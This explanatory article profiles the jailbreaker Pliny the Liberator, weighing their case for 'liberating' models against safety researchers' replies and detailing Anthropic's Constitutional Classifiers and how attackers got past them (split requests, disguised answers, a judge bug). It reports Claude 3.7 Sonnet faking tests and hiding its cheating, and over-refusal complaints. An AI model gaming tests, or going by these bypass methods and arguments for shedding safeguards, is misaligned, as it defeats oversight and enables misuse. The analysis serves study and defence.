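# Pliny the Liberator and the public contest over AI safety training

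## Who is Pliny the Liberator, and what does a jailbreak get past?

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of an X user, @elder_plinius, who publishes jailbreaks of AI models soon after the models come out. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to produce output that its safeguards are meant to block. Pliny started in 2023, for a time under the name "Pliny the Prompter", and has since built a public library of jailbreak prompts and a large online community. They keep their identity private and have given interviews through a voice changer.

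Of Pliny's jailbreaks, the one for GPT-4o has the clearest timeline. OpenAI launched the model, its most capable at the time, at about 10:30 am Pacific time on May 13, 2024, and Pliny posted the jailbreak on X at 2:29 pm, just under four hours later. VentureBeat (2024), the technology news site that reported both times, described it as a fairly simple text with odd symbols and phrasing that anyone could paste into ChatGPT along with their own request. In VentureBeat's two examples, neither very alarming, ChatGPT would then write explicit lyrics or attempt a diagnosis from an uploaded X-ray.

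### What stands between a request and an answer

ChatGPT and its competitors run on large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and write a reply piece by piece. Several safeguards can apply to a request, and they work in different ways.

The system prompt holds the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before the user's message. It may set a tone, describe the available tools or rule out certain subjects. The model processes it in the same stream of text as the user's message. Training teaches the model to give the developer's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that a carefully written message can sometimes override.

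Safety training changes the model itself, teaching it to refuse harmful requests, usually through many examples. This makes harmful answers less likely, but the model keeps what it learned earlier about dangerous subjects, and a request in an unfamiliar enough form may not trigger a refusal.

A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it, and can block either. Pliny and the press mostly use "guardrails" to mean safety training, classifiers and filters together. When someone announces that a jailbreak got past the guardrails, the word alone doesn't make clear which of these it got past.

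If a classifier checks a model's answers, an attacker who gets the model to answer a forbidden question also needs the classifier to miss the answer, and the prompt that worked on the model may not help with that. Pliny's experience fits this. When VentureBeat asked which systems were hardest to break, Pliny named those with strict filters that wipe the whole conversation, such as DeepSeek and Microsoft's Copilot, and those that limit the form of the input, such as voice-only systems. Pliny put GPT-4o among the easiest. The jailbreak of May 13 is therefore mostly evidence about GPT-4o's safety training, and gives little evidence about how a strict outer filter would have held up.

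The layers are separate in other ways too. A user may get a model to reveal its system prompt, the instructions it runs under, without getting it to answer any harmful request. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the trained numbers that make it up. Anyone who downloads one runs it without an outside classifier unless they add one, and they can also retrain it not to refuse.

Some jailbreaks fail because the model cannot follow them. *[WIP] Jailbreak Paradox* (2024) tried a version of Pliny's GPT-4o prompt on three models. Llama-2, an older open-weight model from Meta, did not understand the prompt at all. Tamil-Llama, a version of Llama adapted to the Tamil language, began the refusal that the prompt called for and got no further. A model can also adopt a jailbreak's style without answering the request. GPT-4o took on the peculiar style the prompt asked for, which the paper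 counts as going along with it, but the lines the paper prints from GPT-4o's answer, which are in Tamil, only restate an apology for not being able to respond.

Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unblock. A universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests with one method, while a narrow jailbreak unblocks one specific behavior. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the UK AI Security Institute's attacks on leading models, Davies (2025) explains that the institute concentrates on universal jailbreaks because a harmful project takes many exchanges with a model. Someone pursuing such a project needs a method that repeatedly brings out accurate information, so a single toxic reply is no use to them. Anthropic made the same distinction in June 2026 when it described a reported bypass of its Claude Fable 5 model as "narrow, non-universal", in a statement that the blogger Simon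 Willison reproduced.

Pliny's circle uses "universal" somewhat differently from Davies, who means that a jailbreak works across many requests. The show notes to Latent Space's *Jailbreaking AGI*, a podcast interview with Pliny and their collaborator John V, describe universal jailbreaks as skeleton keys that work across models and across media such as text and images. A prompt could meet that description by working on ten companies' models, even if it only got them to produce song lyrics. The GPT-4o prompt's format looks universal in Davies's sense, since users could insert any question, but VentureBeat's two examples don't show how much of any one class of request it worked on.

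### From prompt games to a hacker collective

Pliny took the name from Pliny the Elder, the Roman naturalist and admiral who died after sailing towards the erupting Vesuvius. They told VentureBeat that they admired his curiosity and bravery, and that the beer named after him was one of their favorites. Asked whether they had jailbroken anything before language models, they answered "nope!" They gave much the same account a year and a half later, in a podcast interview from December 10, 2025. According to TWiT's AI-generated *Intelligent Machines 849 transcript* (2025), Pliny said they were "not technical really before any of this" and came to it through an interest in writing prompts. The hosts wondered afterwards whether that was the whole story, but their only evidence was that Pliny's vocabulary sounded to them like an old hacker's.

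Exactly when Pliny began jailbreaking is a little uncertain. They told VentureBeat in May 2024 that they had started about nine months earlier, around August 2023. On the podcast they said they got into chatbots around the time GPT-4 was about to come out, which was in March 2023. Both dates fit if they spent a few months on ordinary prompting first.

VentureBeat dates the launch of BASI, the Discord community for jailbreaking and prompt writing that Pliny founded, to May 2023, about three months before Pliny's own date for their first jailbreaks. Yet in the same article Pliny says the first members were a handful of Twitter friends who had come across Pliny's early "prompt hacking posts", and that the group set each other challenges such as leaking the instructions of custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for themselves. OpenAI introduced custom GPTs only in November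 2023. The server may have existed before it had much to do with jailbreaking; otherwise, May 2023 is probably too early.

BASI's name seems to come from "Benevolent ASI", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Pliny said the group's ultimate aim was to bring one about. Its nearer aims were to teach people prompt writing and jailbreaking and to advance red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Latent Space counts John V as a co-founder and spells the group's name "Bossy", as it sounds. The group's size is unclear. Latent Space gives 40,000 members, while the host of the December 2025 podcast first said almost 50,000, then corrected himself to more than 100,000, with about 50,000 present at that moment. Discord displays both a total and a count of people online, so the figures may mix the two, or one may be older. None of these figures shows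 how many members write jailbreaks rather than read about them.

L1B3RT4S, pronounced "Libertas", is Pliny's public GitHub collection of jailbreak prompts, with entries for the major companies' models. People look up a model, copy the template and add their own request. Pliny and John V call this kind of template, which tries to do everything in one message, a "hard" jailbreak, and use "soft" for one that builds up over several turns. Pliny told TWiT that an old template with a couple of words changed will often work on a new model, even one from a company whose systems Pliny had never touched.

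Pliny's stated purpose in publishing the prompts is transparency and freedom of information. Publishing also makes them available to AI companies, which Pliny describes as giving the companies "free data". Pliny says many of the prompts still worked after a year in public view. If so, the developers have either failed to fix the weaknesses or not thought them worth fixing.

VentureBeat writes that the GPT-4o prompt worked until OpenAI patched it, but in the interview in the same article, Pliny says that to their knowledge none of their jailbreaks had ever been fully patched. Pliny says that whenever someone told them a prompt had stopped working, a few retries or a couple of changed words brought it back. Both statements can be true, because a company can quickly train a model to refuse one particular text without fixing the underlying weakness, so that the published wording fails and a close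 variant succeeds. But VentureBeat describes no test of the prompt after the patch, and Pliny's word is the only evidence that the variants worked. By December 2025, Pliny acknowledged that some companies had trained their models on Pliny's own inputs and outputs, and that those models had become "a little harder" to break with a single message. Pliny said that breaking them now took some adjustment and perhaps a few more steps.

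A second collection, Claritas (Pliny writes it CL4R1T4S), holds system prompts that Pliny and others have extracted from commercial products. Companies often keep these instructions private, and Pliny compares publishing them to printing an ingredient list. Pliny checks an extraction by repeating it in new conversations to see whether the same text comes back. This is a sensible test because a model inventing its instructions would be unlikely to produce the same long passage twice. Matching text could still be incomplete, though, and only the company can confirm it.

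Pliny has automated part of the work. They told VentureBeat in 2024 that they loved building agents, programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. By late 2025 they were using language models to elaborate their prompts, along with their own tool for rewriting text into other forms. Pliny was also doing contract work in 2024 that included some red teaming, and by December 2025 described occasional part-time work for various organizations, sometimes including the AI laboratories.

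BT6, an offshoot led by Pliny and John V, is a hacker collective that vets its members, unlike BASI, which anyone can join. According to Latent Space, the group says it had 28 "operators" in December 2025, who had joined in two cohorts after checks on skill and integrity. Web Directions' *Jailbreaking AGI*, a summary of the Latent Space interview, describes BT6's red teaming as "full-stack", meaning that it attacks the whole product around a model as well as the model itself. The group prefers work whose data it can publish, a condition that has caused trouble with the laboratories.

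By then Pliny had mainstream recognition. TIME (2025) listed them among the "Thinkers" in its TIME100 AI list of influential people in the field, in the issue dated September 8, 2025, with the job title "Digital jailbreaker". According to the entry, they had more than 100,000 followers on X.

Pliny may have influenced the models themselves. Many of Pliny's prompts include a signature, a decorative dividing line with their name worked into it. Latent Space writes that this "Pliny divider" is now so deep in model weights that it turns up "unbidden" in WhatsApp messages. This is plausible, because models learn from public text and can reproduce strings that appear often enough in it. L1B3RT4S is public and widely copied, and by Pliny's account some companies deliberately train on Pliny's prompts. But the WhatsApp story is an anecdote from the interview, and no independent confirmation of it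 has surfaced. A test would sample many outputs from conversations with no link to Pliny, rule out stored memory and web search as sources of the string, and count how often it appears. *[WIP] Jailbreak Paradox* prints a GPT-4o answer that contains the signature, but the prompt had asked for it.

### How far "within hours" can be trusted

Most descriptions of Pliny claim that Pliny breaks every new model almost at once, but they differ on how quickly. TIME's entry says it happens "mere hours after release". Pliny told TWiT that it had been "day one every time" and that they had not yet met a model they could not jailbreak. The podcast's episode page, *AI Cricket Sorting* (2025), says "within days". For GPT-4o, both the launch time and the time of Pliny's post are known. Verifying the claim for every model would require both times for each one and a fixed definition of a break, which neither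 Pliny nor the journalists who repeat the claim have supplied.

Pliny's test is informal. Asked how they know they have succeeded, they said they like to ask for a drug recipe, because every company forbids it and they can now recognise a real answer at a glance. This quickly shows whether refusals have broken down, but it is much weaker evidence that the answer is correct, and it does not measure uplift, the help a model gives toward causing harm beyond what a person could get from other available sources. An output that looks alarming in a screenshot can fail every check in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which sets out a way of grading jailbreaks. Its graders had to look for subtle factual errors and unrealistic content, give no credit for general harmless information, and heavily mark down unreadable answers.

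The public doesn't see the failed attempts. Pliny describes the work as "a lot of trial and error", and their remark about needing a few retries implies that even a working prompt sometimes fails. If each attempt has a chance p of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A model that refuses 95 percent of the time therefore has about a 92 percent chance of complying at least once in 50 attempts. "Jailbroken on day one" would be true of both that model and one that complied every time, so a reader needs the number of attempts to tell them apart. Not every jailbreaker is so quick, either. Tagliabue, another jailbreaker who, like Pliny, is not a software developer, told The Guardian about spending hours manipulating a chatbot.

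The UK AI Security Institute records how long its attacks take. Davies reports that one model took about 10 minutes to break with an attack that was already public, while another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. The time also depends on the subject of the request. On a single model, the team needed around five hours to get past the safeguards on biological misuse and around 10 minutes for other kinds of harmful request, because the developer had concentrated on the biological safeguards. Davies gives this as the reason posts on X make jailbreaking look so easy. A company may report strong protection in one narrow area while someone posts a toxic answer from a different area soon after launch, and both reports are accurate.

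Like Pliny's results, the institute's show that a determined attacker can get through. As of December 2025, Davies's team had jailbroken every model it had tested. But the phrase "within hours" would also cover seven hours of work by a specialist team.

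## Why does Pliny want AI models "liberated", and how do safety researchers answer?

Pliny's reasons are partly a matter of temperament. They told VentureBeat that they "intensely dislike" being told they can't do something, and that a new jailbreak feels like a personal victory over all the researchers and resources behind a model. Their other reasons are closer to a political position. On TWiT, Pliny said that information should probably be free "in most cases", with a few exceptions, and that letting the companies that make the models also decide what is acceptable is a slippery slope. Pliny calls chatbots "exocortexes", or outer brains, because more than a billion people now do some of their thinking through them. In the Latent Space interview, they said that people and models are heading for a symbiosis in which the freedom of each will reflect the freedom of the other.

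"Liberating" a model is therefore at least as much about the user as about the model. Pliny makes five more specific arguments across these interviews. They are largely independent, and some are much better than others.

### Guardrails always give way

Pliny told VentureBeat that guardrails and content filters are "relatively fruitless endeavors". Pliny's reasoning is that every model so far has been jailbroken, and companies keep adding new kinds of input, longer conversations and more tools, which give attackers new places to look for weaknesses. Defenders have to cover all of these because an attacker needs only one way in.

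The premises hold up fairly well. The UK AI Security Institute has also broken every model it tested. Prompt injection is a related attack in which someone plants instructions in material that a model reads. Researchers whom Willison quotes think defending against it will remain "whack-a-mole" unless models get much better at identifying whose words they are reading.

But a safeguard can be worth having even if it sometimes fails. In *Un-Jailbreakable AI Models Aren't a Thing*, the AI researcher Goertzel compares a model to a house. Nobody can make a house impossible to burgle, but the owner can reduce the risk and keep it low. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance that each jailbreak attempt works from 50 percent to 1 percent. An attacker then needs 100 attempts on average instead of two. The model is still "jailbreakable" in Pliny's sense, but someone who gives up after 20 attempts has about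 an 18 percent chance of succeeding.

Failed attempts can also get an attacker caught. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the company bans the attacker after a failed attempt with probability d, the chance of succeeding before a ban is p / (p + d(1 − p)). With d at 10 percent, an attacker facing the weaker safeguard gets through about 91 percent of the time, and one facing the stronger safeguard about 9 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, and someone who can keep opening new accounts will succeed more often. The calculation also applies only to attackers who have to find a working prompt themselves. Once somebody posts one, others can copy it with almost no effort.

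Pliny concedes some of this. They said on Latent Space that defenders sometimes find clever ways to lock down particular areas, and told TWiT that companies might eventually get a system narrow enough to behave as they want. Pliny's objection then becomes that the companies would be giving up too much for the protection, and that attackers would go elsewhere anyway.

### What guardrails cost

Pliny thinks AI safeguards block useful work. They told TWiT about a man they thought was a chemistry professor, who ran a nonprofit building AI agents for chemistry research. Pliny said Claude's classifier was so sensitive that the man could no longer use the model for his harmless work, so Pliny jailbroke it to get the information he needed. In 2026, users complained that Claude Fable 5 similarly refused harmless requests.

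Over-refusal is a real problem, though the chemist's story comes only from Pliny and can't show how common it is. The story also supports a more modest remedy than Pliny's. A company could make the classifier more accurate, or exempt chemists whose identity it has checked and keep the classifier for everyone else. To choose between these options, it would help to know how many harmless requests the classifier blocks for each harmful one it stops.

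Pliny also says that guardrails "lobotomize" models, and that companies that care less about guardrails seem to get better benchmark scores for a model's size. Safety training could make a model less capable, but a classifier can only withhold answers and doesn't change the model's abilities. Comparing companies doesn't show how much safety training harms a model, because their models also differ in training data, computing power and much else. A fair test would compare the same model before and after safety training.

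The stronger part of Pliny's argument is that guardrails hide what a model can do. If a model refuses every question about a dangerous subject, outsiders learn very little about its abilities. Pliny says that even well-known researchers struggle to get versions without guardrails, so independent researchers have to keep up with jailbreaking to explore what the models can do. Pliny calls this work "danger research" and judges a company's safety by how much it speeds up this exploration.

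Safety researchers can accept nearly all of that and still object to the remedy. A company could give unguarded models to vetted outside researchers without unlocking the same abilities for everybody. Pliny answers that the labs have too few people to explore everything, and that "many hands make light work". The disagreement is then about whether a few hundred vetted researchers would find most of what a large public community finds.

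### Publishing the prompts

Pliny's public prompt collection, L1B3RT4S, is based on the idea that disclosure is "a public service". Pliny argues that the weaknesses exist whether or not anyone writes about them, and that publishing them warns the public and does part of the companies' job for them. When VentureBeat asked about critics who call jailbreaking dangerous, Pliny replied that "offense is the best defense" and that red teaming, "when done responsibly", is the best chance of finding harmful weaknesses in time.

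But a published prompt also reaches people who could never have written it. Planning and carrying out a mass-casualty attack takes special knowledge, and Klempner (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Extremist Capability*, argues that a lack of skill has historically limited such attacks more than a lack of motive. If that's right, the people to worry about are those with the motive but not the skill, and a copy-and-paste template removes one of their obstacles. How much this matters depends on whether the model's answers would help them once they got past its guardrails.

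The standard compromise in computer security is to tell the software's maker about a flaw privately, allow some weeks or months for a fix, and then publish. This works less well for language models, because a company may manage to block only the wording it was sent, and the underlying weakness could still be there when the fix period ends.

A delay would still give the company time to block the known wording and watch for people using it. A researcher can also announce a jailbreak but send the working prompt only to the companies, as some jailbreakers do. The public then learns that the model can be broken, but other researchers can't check the result or build on it, which matters a lot to Pliny.

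Pliny's own evidence weakens the public-service argument. If many of the prompts still worked after a year in public, anyone could use them during that year, and the companies had not produced a lasting fix. Pliny can fairly blame the companies for that, but the main remaining benefit is public awareness, which doesn't require a working prompt.

Pliny also does not always publish immediately. They told TWiT that they had made "plenty of responsible disclosures", but gave no details. On Latent Space, they called for companies to release the data from jailbreaking contests, but accepted that this could happen after a delay.

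### Open models and the physical world

Pliny's best argument holds even if a company solves jailbreaking. Pliny told TWiT that a serious attacker would switch to an open-weight model and retrain it for the malicious task. For the same reason, Pliny said on Latent Space that connecting guardrails with safety is "a waste of time". Pliny thinks safety work should go into the systems around the model and into "meatspace", the physical world.

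The argument about surrounding systems is sound. Pliny says their contract work includes stopping AI agents from leaking data such as a customer's credit card number, and that they recommend fixing the surrounding system before retraining the model. An agent that has no access to the card number can't leak it, whatever prompt it receives.

Pliny's example of a control in the physical world is the limit on buying a medicine that people use to make an illegal drug. Pliny expects similar controls to work for the other dangers that people fear from AI. But people still make the drug, so the limit has also failed by the standard Pliny applies to guardrails. The reason to keep the limit is that it makes the drug harder to produce, and the same reasoning supports guardrails. Some dangers also have no ingredient to control. One is malware (harmful software), which was Pliny's own example of what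 an attacker could make with an open model.

Pliny also told TWiT that it might be "a different story" if the labs were far enough ahead of open models to keep things under control. The argument therefore depends on how far ahead they are. Even a short lead has some value, because if open models gain a dangerous ability six months after closed ones, guardrails that hold for those six months give defenders time to prepare.

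### Do guardrails do nothing for real safety?

The claim that guardrails do "nothing for real safety" is the Latent Space hosts' wording, from their show notes. In the recording, Pliny is a little more careful, saying that a lab's success in locking down one benchmark has "very little to do with" what Pliny considers real-world safety. The phrase "security theater", also in the notes, seems to have come from one of the hosts. Two findings are relevant to both versions of the claim.

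In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had misused Claude for cyber espionage. According to Pliny and John V, the attackers worked through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The case shows that Claude's guardrails were not enough to stop capable attackers, which should worry anyone who relies on guardrails alone. But it can't show that guardrails do nothing, because it leaves out everyone who tried something similar and gave up.

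The case also fits poorly with the idea that seasoned attackers switch models. These attackers used a guarded commercial model when open ones were available. Perhaps Claude was better at the job, or its guardrails weren't enough trouble to make them switch. Because they worked through Anthropic's own service, the company could detect them. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no AI company could have noticed.

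Latent Space credits Pliny with predicting this attack. In the recording, John V said that Pliny had posted about the technique in December and that it then took eleven months to happen. The dates fit, since December 2024 to November 2025 is eleven months, and Pliny said they had found the technique while jailbreaking Claude's computer-use feature, which was new in late 2024. But nobody in the recording reads the post out or gives its exact date, so the claim rests on John V's memory and on Pliny's own view that the attackers did the same thing. Without the wording, it is impossible to tell whether the post was a specific forecast or a general warning that such misuse was possible. One host also suggested that people in the field had seen nothing really new in the attack. If so, Pliny may well have been right early, but others probably were too.

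The second finding is more favorable to Pliny. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks. If a model gives novices little practical help, jailbreaking it would do little to help them cause harm, so its guardrails would prevent little.

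A finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that there was no difference, though. To take invented numbers, if 5 out of 75 people succeeded without AI and 10 out of 75 succeeded with it, the success rate would have doubled, but the difference would still not be statistically significant. The trial also studied novices doing laboratory work with models that are now more than a year old, so it is weak evidence about experts, later models or hacking, where a model can carry out much of the work itself. And it tested the effect of AI help. To measure the effect of guardrails, researchers would have to compare people using guarded models with people using unguarded ones.

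People much more worried about AI than Pliny have also doubted that safety training had prevented much harm. The newsletter *AI #100* (thezvi, 2025) reproduces a January 2025 exchange started by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is known for arguing that advanced AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky proposed counting an "alignment victory" only where AIs could do some kind of damage but don't, either because they are all so well aligned or because good AIs are defeating bad ones. He didn't think there had been any so far. One person replied that without any safety training there would have been perhaps ten extra deaths at most. Another, who admitted to speculating, thought bomb instructions would have caused at least one more injury or death.

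These are guesses about the models of early 2025, but they separate two claims that Pliny tends to combine: that guardrails have prevented little harm, and that they will stay unimportant as models improve. The first may be true because the models weren't yet capable of much, which Yudkowsky calls "passive safety", but that is no reason to believe the second.

### Misuse is not misalignment

Jailbreaks test only part of what Yudkowsky's word "alignment" covers. A model is aligned if its aims fit what its developers and users intend. In a jailbreak, the harmful aim belongs to the user, who steers the model past its rules. The jailbreak shows that the model resists misuse poorly, but not that it has harmful aims of its own.

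A model that is easy to trick could otherwise behave well, while one that refuses every jailbreak could still deceive its users. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, collects examples of such deception. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on hard programming problems by faking tests. One user reported that it apologized when caught, then went back to cheating in places that were harder to spot. A perfect defense against jailbreaks would not have helped that user, who wanted working code.

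The two problems share a cause, since in both cases training has failed to make the model behave reliably. This may be why Yudkowsky takes an interest in Pliny. According to *the man who breaks every ai in hours*, a post on the personal blog apurvns, Yudkowsky wrote on January 21, 2025 that no AI company on Earth could stop Pliny for 24 hours, and meant it as a criticism of the companies. The blog isn't very reliable. It cites a VentureBeat article for the claim that the GPT-4o jailbreak produced nuclear weapon plans, but the article doesn't mention any such plans. Still, the reported remark would fit with what Yudkowsky was saying about alignment victories at about the same time.

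On this reading, if companies can't make today's models follow a rule for one day, there is little reason to trust those companies with far more powerful models. That inference is reasonable but incomplete, because Pliny deliberately searches for inputs that break a model, and a model with good aims would have no reason to run that search against itself. So one could hope to give a model good aims without first making it jailbreak-proof. There is less reason for that hope if the model has to act among many people and other AIs that are trying to manipulate it.

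Pliny and John V care about this larger problem too. John V told Latent Space that they favor mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, over "putting bubble wrap on everything". Many alignment researchers would agree that interpretability is worth pursuing, though most would want to keep safeguards in place in the meantime.

### The "chains"

Finally, Pliny told VentureBeat that it would "most likely be better" to remove the "chains" from AI, partly because that would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

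This argument assumes a lot about AI minds. Future systems would have to be sentient, or at least have interests that people can frustrate. They would have to see refusal training as something people did to them rather than part of what they are. They would also have to care how people treated earlier models, and respond to kindness with cooperation. Any of this could be true, but a jailbreak is almost no evidence for it. The prompt may shape the uninhibited character that appears after a jailbreak as much as training shapes the polite assistant. Pliny partly acknowledges this, describing the model to TWiT as an "alien intelligence" and also as "kind of a mirror".

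A jailbreak gives the model little freedom, because the model stops following the company's rules and starts doing what the user asks instead. If models have interests, manipulating them for hours might be a worse way to treat them than teaching them to decline some requests.

Safety researchers have a more direct objection to freeing a powerful AI. In another exchange that thezvi reproduces, an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon argued that it was wrong to try to enslave a god, and that people should "summon an angel instead and let it be free". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, answered that people had better be very confident that the alignment was real. Thezvi added that setting such a system free leaves only one chance to get everything right, and amounts to losing control by design. They were discussing superintelligence, and freeing it is a much bigger step than removing a chatbot's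 filters. But Pliny's argument also covers future AI, where it depends on the new minds being friendly. Pliny seems to expect that they will be, after some chaos on the way, and told TWiT that "Love wins long term."

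## What do Pliny and the laboratories disagree about in paid red teaming?

AI companies pay outsiders to attack their models, and Pliny sometimes does this work. Pliny's main disagreement with the companies is over who gets to see the results. This surfaced in February 2025, when Anthropic invited the public to jailbreak a version of Claude protected by a new safeguard. Pliny tried, ran into a bug, and then refused to continue unless Anthropic published the data it was collecting.

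### How the safeguard works

The first Constitutional Classifiers were two safety classifiers, one for the user's message and one for Claude's answer. They are named after a "constitution", a written list of rules about what Claude may and may not help with. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post announcing the system, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

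Anthropic turns these rules into training data. A language model without safety training writes harmful and harmless requests and answers for the categories in the rules. Models then translate and paraphrase the examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. Contractors supply ordinary questions so that the classifiers learn not to flag them. If a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate new examples. As Claude writes each word or piece of a word, the output classifier estimates how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and it cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

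*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a first test run through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. The 183 active participants tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 each time. They spent more than 3,000 hours on it, and nobody found one jailbreak that worked on all ten. But the prototype they tested also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product.

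Anthropic then built a more practical version and tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent.

Sharma and colleagues also compared the layers of defense on a sample of prompts from the earlier test. Safety training alone cut the success rate only from about 16 percent to about 14 percent, while adding both of the prototype's classifiers cut it to 0.5 percent. Pliny has a point that safety training does little against a determined attacker, but these numbers are hard to reconcile with calling content filters "relatively fruitless".

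### Eight levels and a bug

No human attackers had tried to break the practical version before the public demo opened on February 3, 2025. The demo had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons. An automated judge, itself a Claude model, compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards to decide whether it was detailed enough to pass.

Pliny told Latent Space that people on X urged them to try. Pliny got about four levels in with a modified version of "God Mode", an old template of theirs that they said Anthropic had "trained pretty heavily against". Then the interface stopped showing new questions. Pliny resubmitted their old answer, the judge accepted it, and they kept clicking until they reached the final message. They explained this on X and posted a video. VentureBeat reported on launch day that a bug had let Pliny and others advance without jailbreaking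 the model. By Pliny's account, Anthropic fixed the bug, said its servers showed no winner yet, and sent Pliny back to the first level.

Pliny was reluctant to start again for nothing. They asked whether Anthropic would "open source this data set that you're farming from the community for free". On February 5, Anthropic announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Pliny says they had expected a bounty and had already decided that money wouldn't be enough. Anthropic did not agree to release the data, and Pliny did not take part.

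Pliny also argued with Jan Leike, a former OpenAI alignment researcher who had moved to Anthropic. Leike asked for the same jailbreak on all eight levels. VentureBeat's launch-day article had already described the challenge that way, so one of the Latent Space hosts was wrong to think Leike had changed the rules. Pliny made a better objection by asking what "one jailbreak" means when the questions change and the attack takes several turns. Anthropic later had to decide this itself, and classed one winning entry as borderline because the entrant had changed the prompt substantially for some questions and fed in parts of the answer to the last one.

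For the first five days, nobody passed all eight levels. On February 9 Leike announced the first success, in a post that The Decoder (2025) reproduced, and added that nobody had found a universal jailbreak yet. By the time the challenge closed the next day, four entries had passed. Valen Tagliabue, the jailbreaker from The Guardian's article, was first. The team of Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova had the only clearly universal jailbreak. Anthropic rewarded all four entries, paying $55,000 in total. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the same figure.

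Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. According to its chart, 339 people passed the first question, so the count probably leaves out anyone who didn't.

The classifiers therefore failed, but only after a lot of effort. The contest was also easier than a real attack in some ways. Participants learned from the judge at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week and didn't investigate people who repeatedly triggered the classifiers. Pliny's unfinished run doesn't show whether Pliny would have won.

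### Was the judge "buggy"?

Pliny told Latent Space that the judge produced many false positives and false negatives, and compared the challenge to playing skee ball with a broken sensor. Anthropic's figures suggest a much smaller problem. The judge refused to grade about 1 percent of submissions, and regrading would have changed the result for 0.26 percent of all submissions.

The errors weren't spread evenly, though. On question 4, the judge refused 10 percent of submissions. If refusals were independent, someone who submitted ten answers would have had about a 65 percent chance of at least one refusal. Pliny got stuck around the fourth level, so the judge may well have looked worse to them than its average error rate suggests. Most people resubmitted, which usually solved the problem.

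The 0.26 percent figure also can't show how accurate the judge was. A rerun can reveal inconsistent verdicts, but not answers the judge would get wrong both times. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the similar grader in their earlier test had trouble telling harmless knowledge from actionable instructions. The best entries in that test mostly exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that scored points through volume. So Pliny was probably right that the judge made both kinds of mistake, but there is no good evidence that it made many.

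The levels Pliny clicked through are weak evidence against the judge, because the judge could have been correct to accept the old answer if the system was still grading the old question.

### Should Anthropic have published the data?

The case for releasing the data is fairly strong. Only Anthropic could check the judge's decisions, and a release would have let outsiders check them too. Smaller companies could have trained their own defenses on more than 300,000 real exchanges with attackers. The attackers were also paid little for their work. The $55,000 they received for 3,700 hours comes to about $15 an hour, and all of it went to the four winning entries.

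But the data included prompts that had drawn out detailed answers about chemical weapons. Anthropic could easily have deleted the answers. The prompts are harder to deal with because, in Pliny's experience, templates often work on other companies' models too.

The risk also depended on timing. In February 2025 Anthropic had not yet put the classifiers on its public models, so an attacker had little need for a prompt that could beat them. But the company came to rely on them, and Anthropic (2025) announced in May that it was moving its bounty participants to testing the classifiers on the new Claude Opus 4. By then a public archive of successful attacks would have been much more useful to an attacker, unless Anthropic had already fixed the weaknesses.

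Since Pliny accepts a delay, a reasonable compromise would have been to publish the failed attempts fairly soon, leaving out anything close to a working attack, and to publish the successful prompts once they no longer worked. The failed attempts would need careful sorting, because a small change might make one succeed. Anthropic would also decide when a weakness was fixed, and Pliny might not trust it to do that.

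### What changed in January 2026

Anthropic eventually published a general account of how people had beaten the older classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of attack. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless text. Others got Claude to disguise its answer so that a classifier that checked only the answer would miss the meaning. These attacks often also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74 percent to 32 percent under one attack and to 49 percent under another.

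The new system reads the answer together with the question, which makes disguises easier to spot. Doing this for every conversation would take too much computation, so a lightweight first check called a probe monitors the model's internal activity for signs of harm as it writes. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of traffic on to a full classifier. Anthropic says the system adds roughly 1 percent to the computation required.

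The new system refused 0.05 percent of traffic. Anthropic calls this an 87 percent drop from the original, based on the 0.38 percent reported in the 2025 paper. When Cunningham and colleagues measured a last-generation system themselves, it refused 0.073 percent, which makes the drop closer to a third.

Paid testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, and no universal jailbreak. The older system had shown 13 in 695,000 attempts. At the older system's rate, testers would find between three and four in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12 percent of the time by chance. The new system is probably harder to break, but the count alone is not decisive.

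A footnote in the same paper reports that paid testers found no universal jailbreak of an intermediate version, but experts working outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. This is relevant to Pliny's boycott because a clean result from a bounty depends on who took part. If a laboratory's terms keep some of the best attackers away, the laboratory learns less from the test.

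### OpenAI's ban and its open contest

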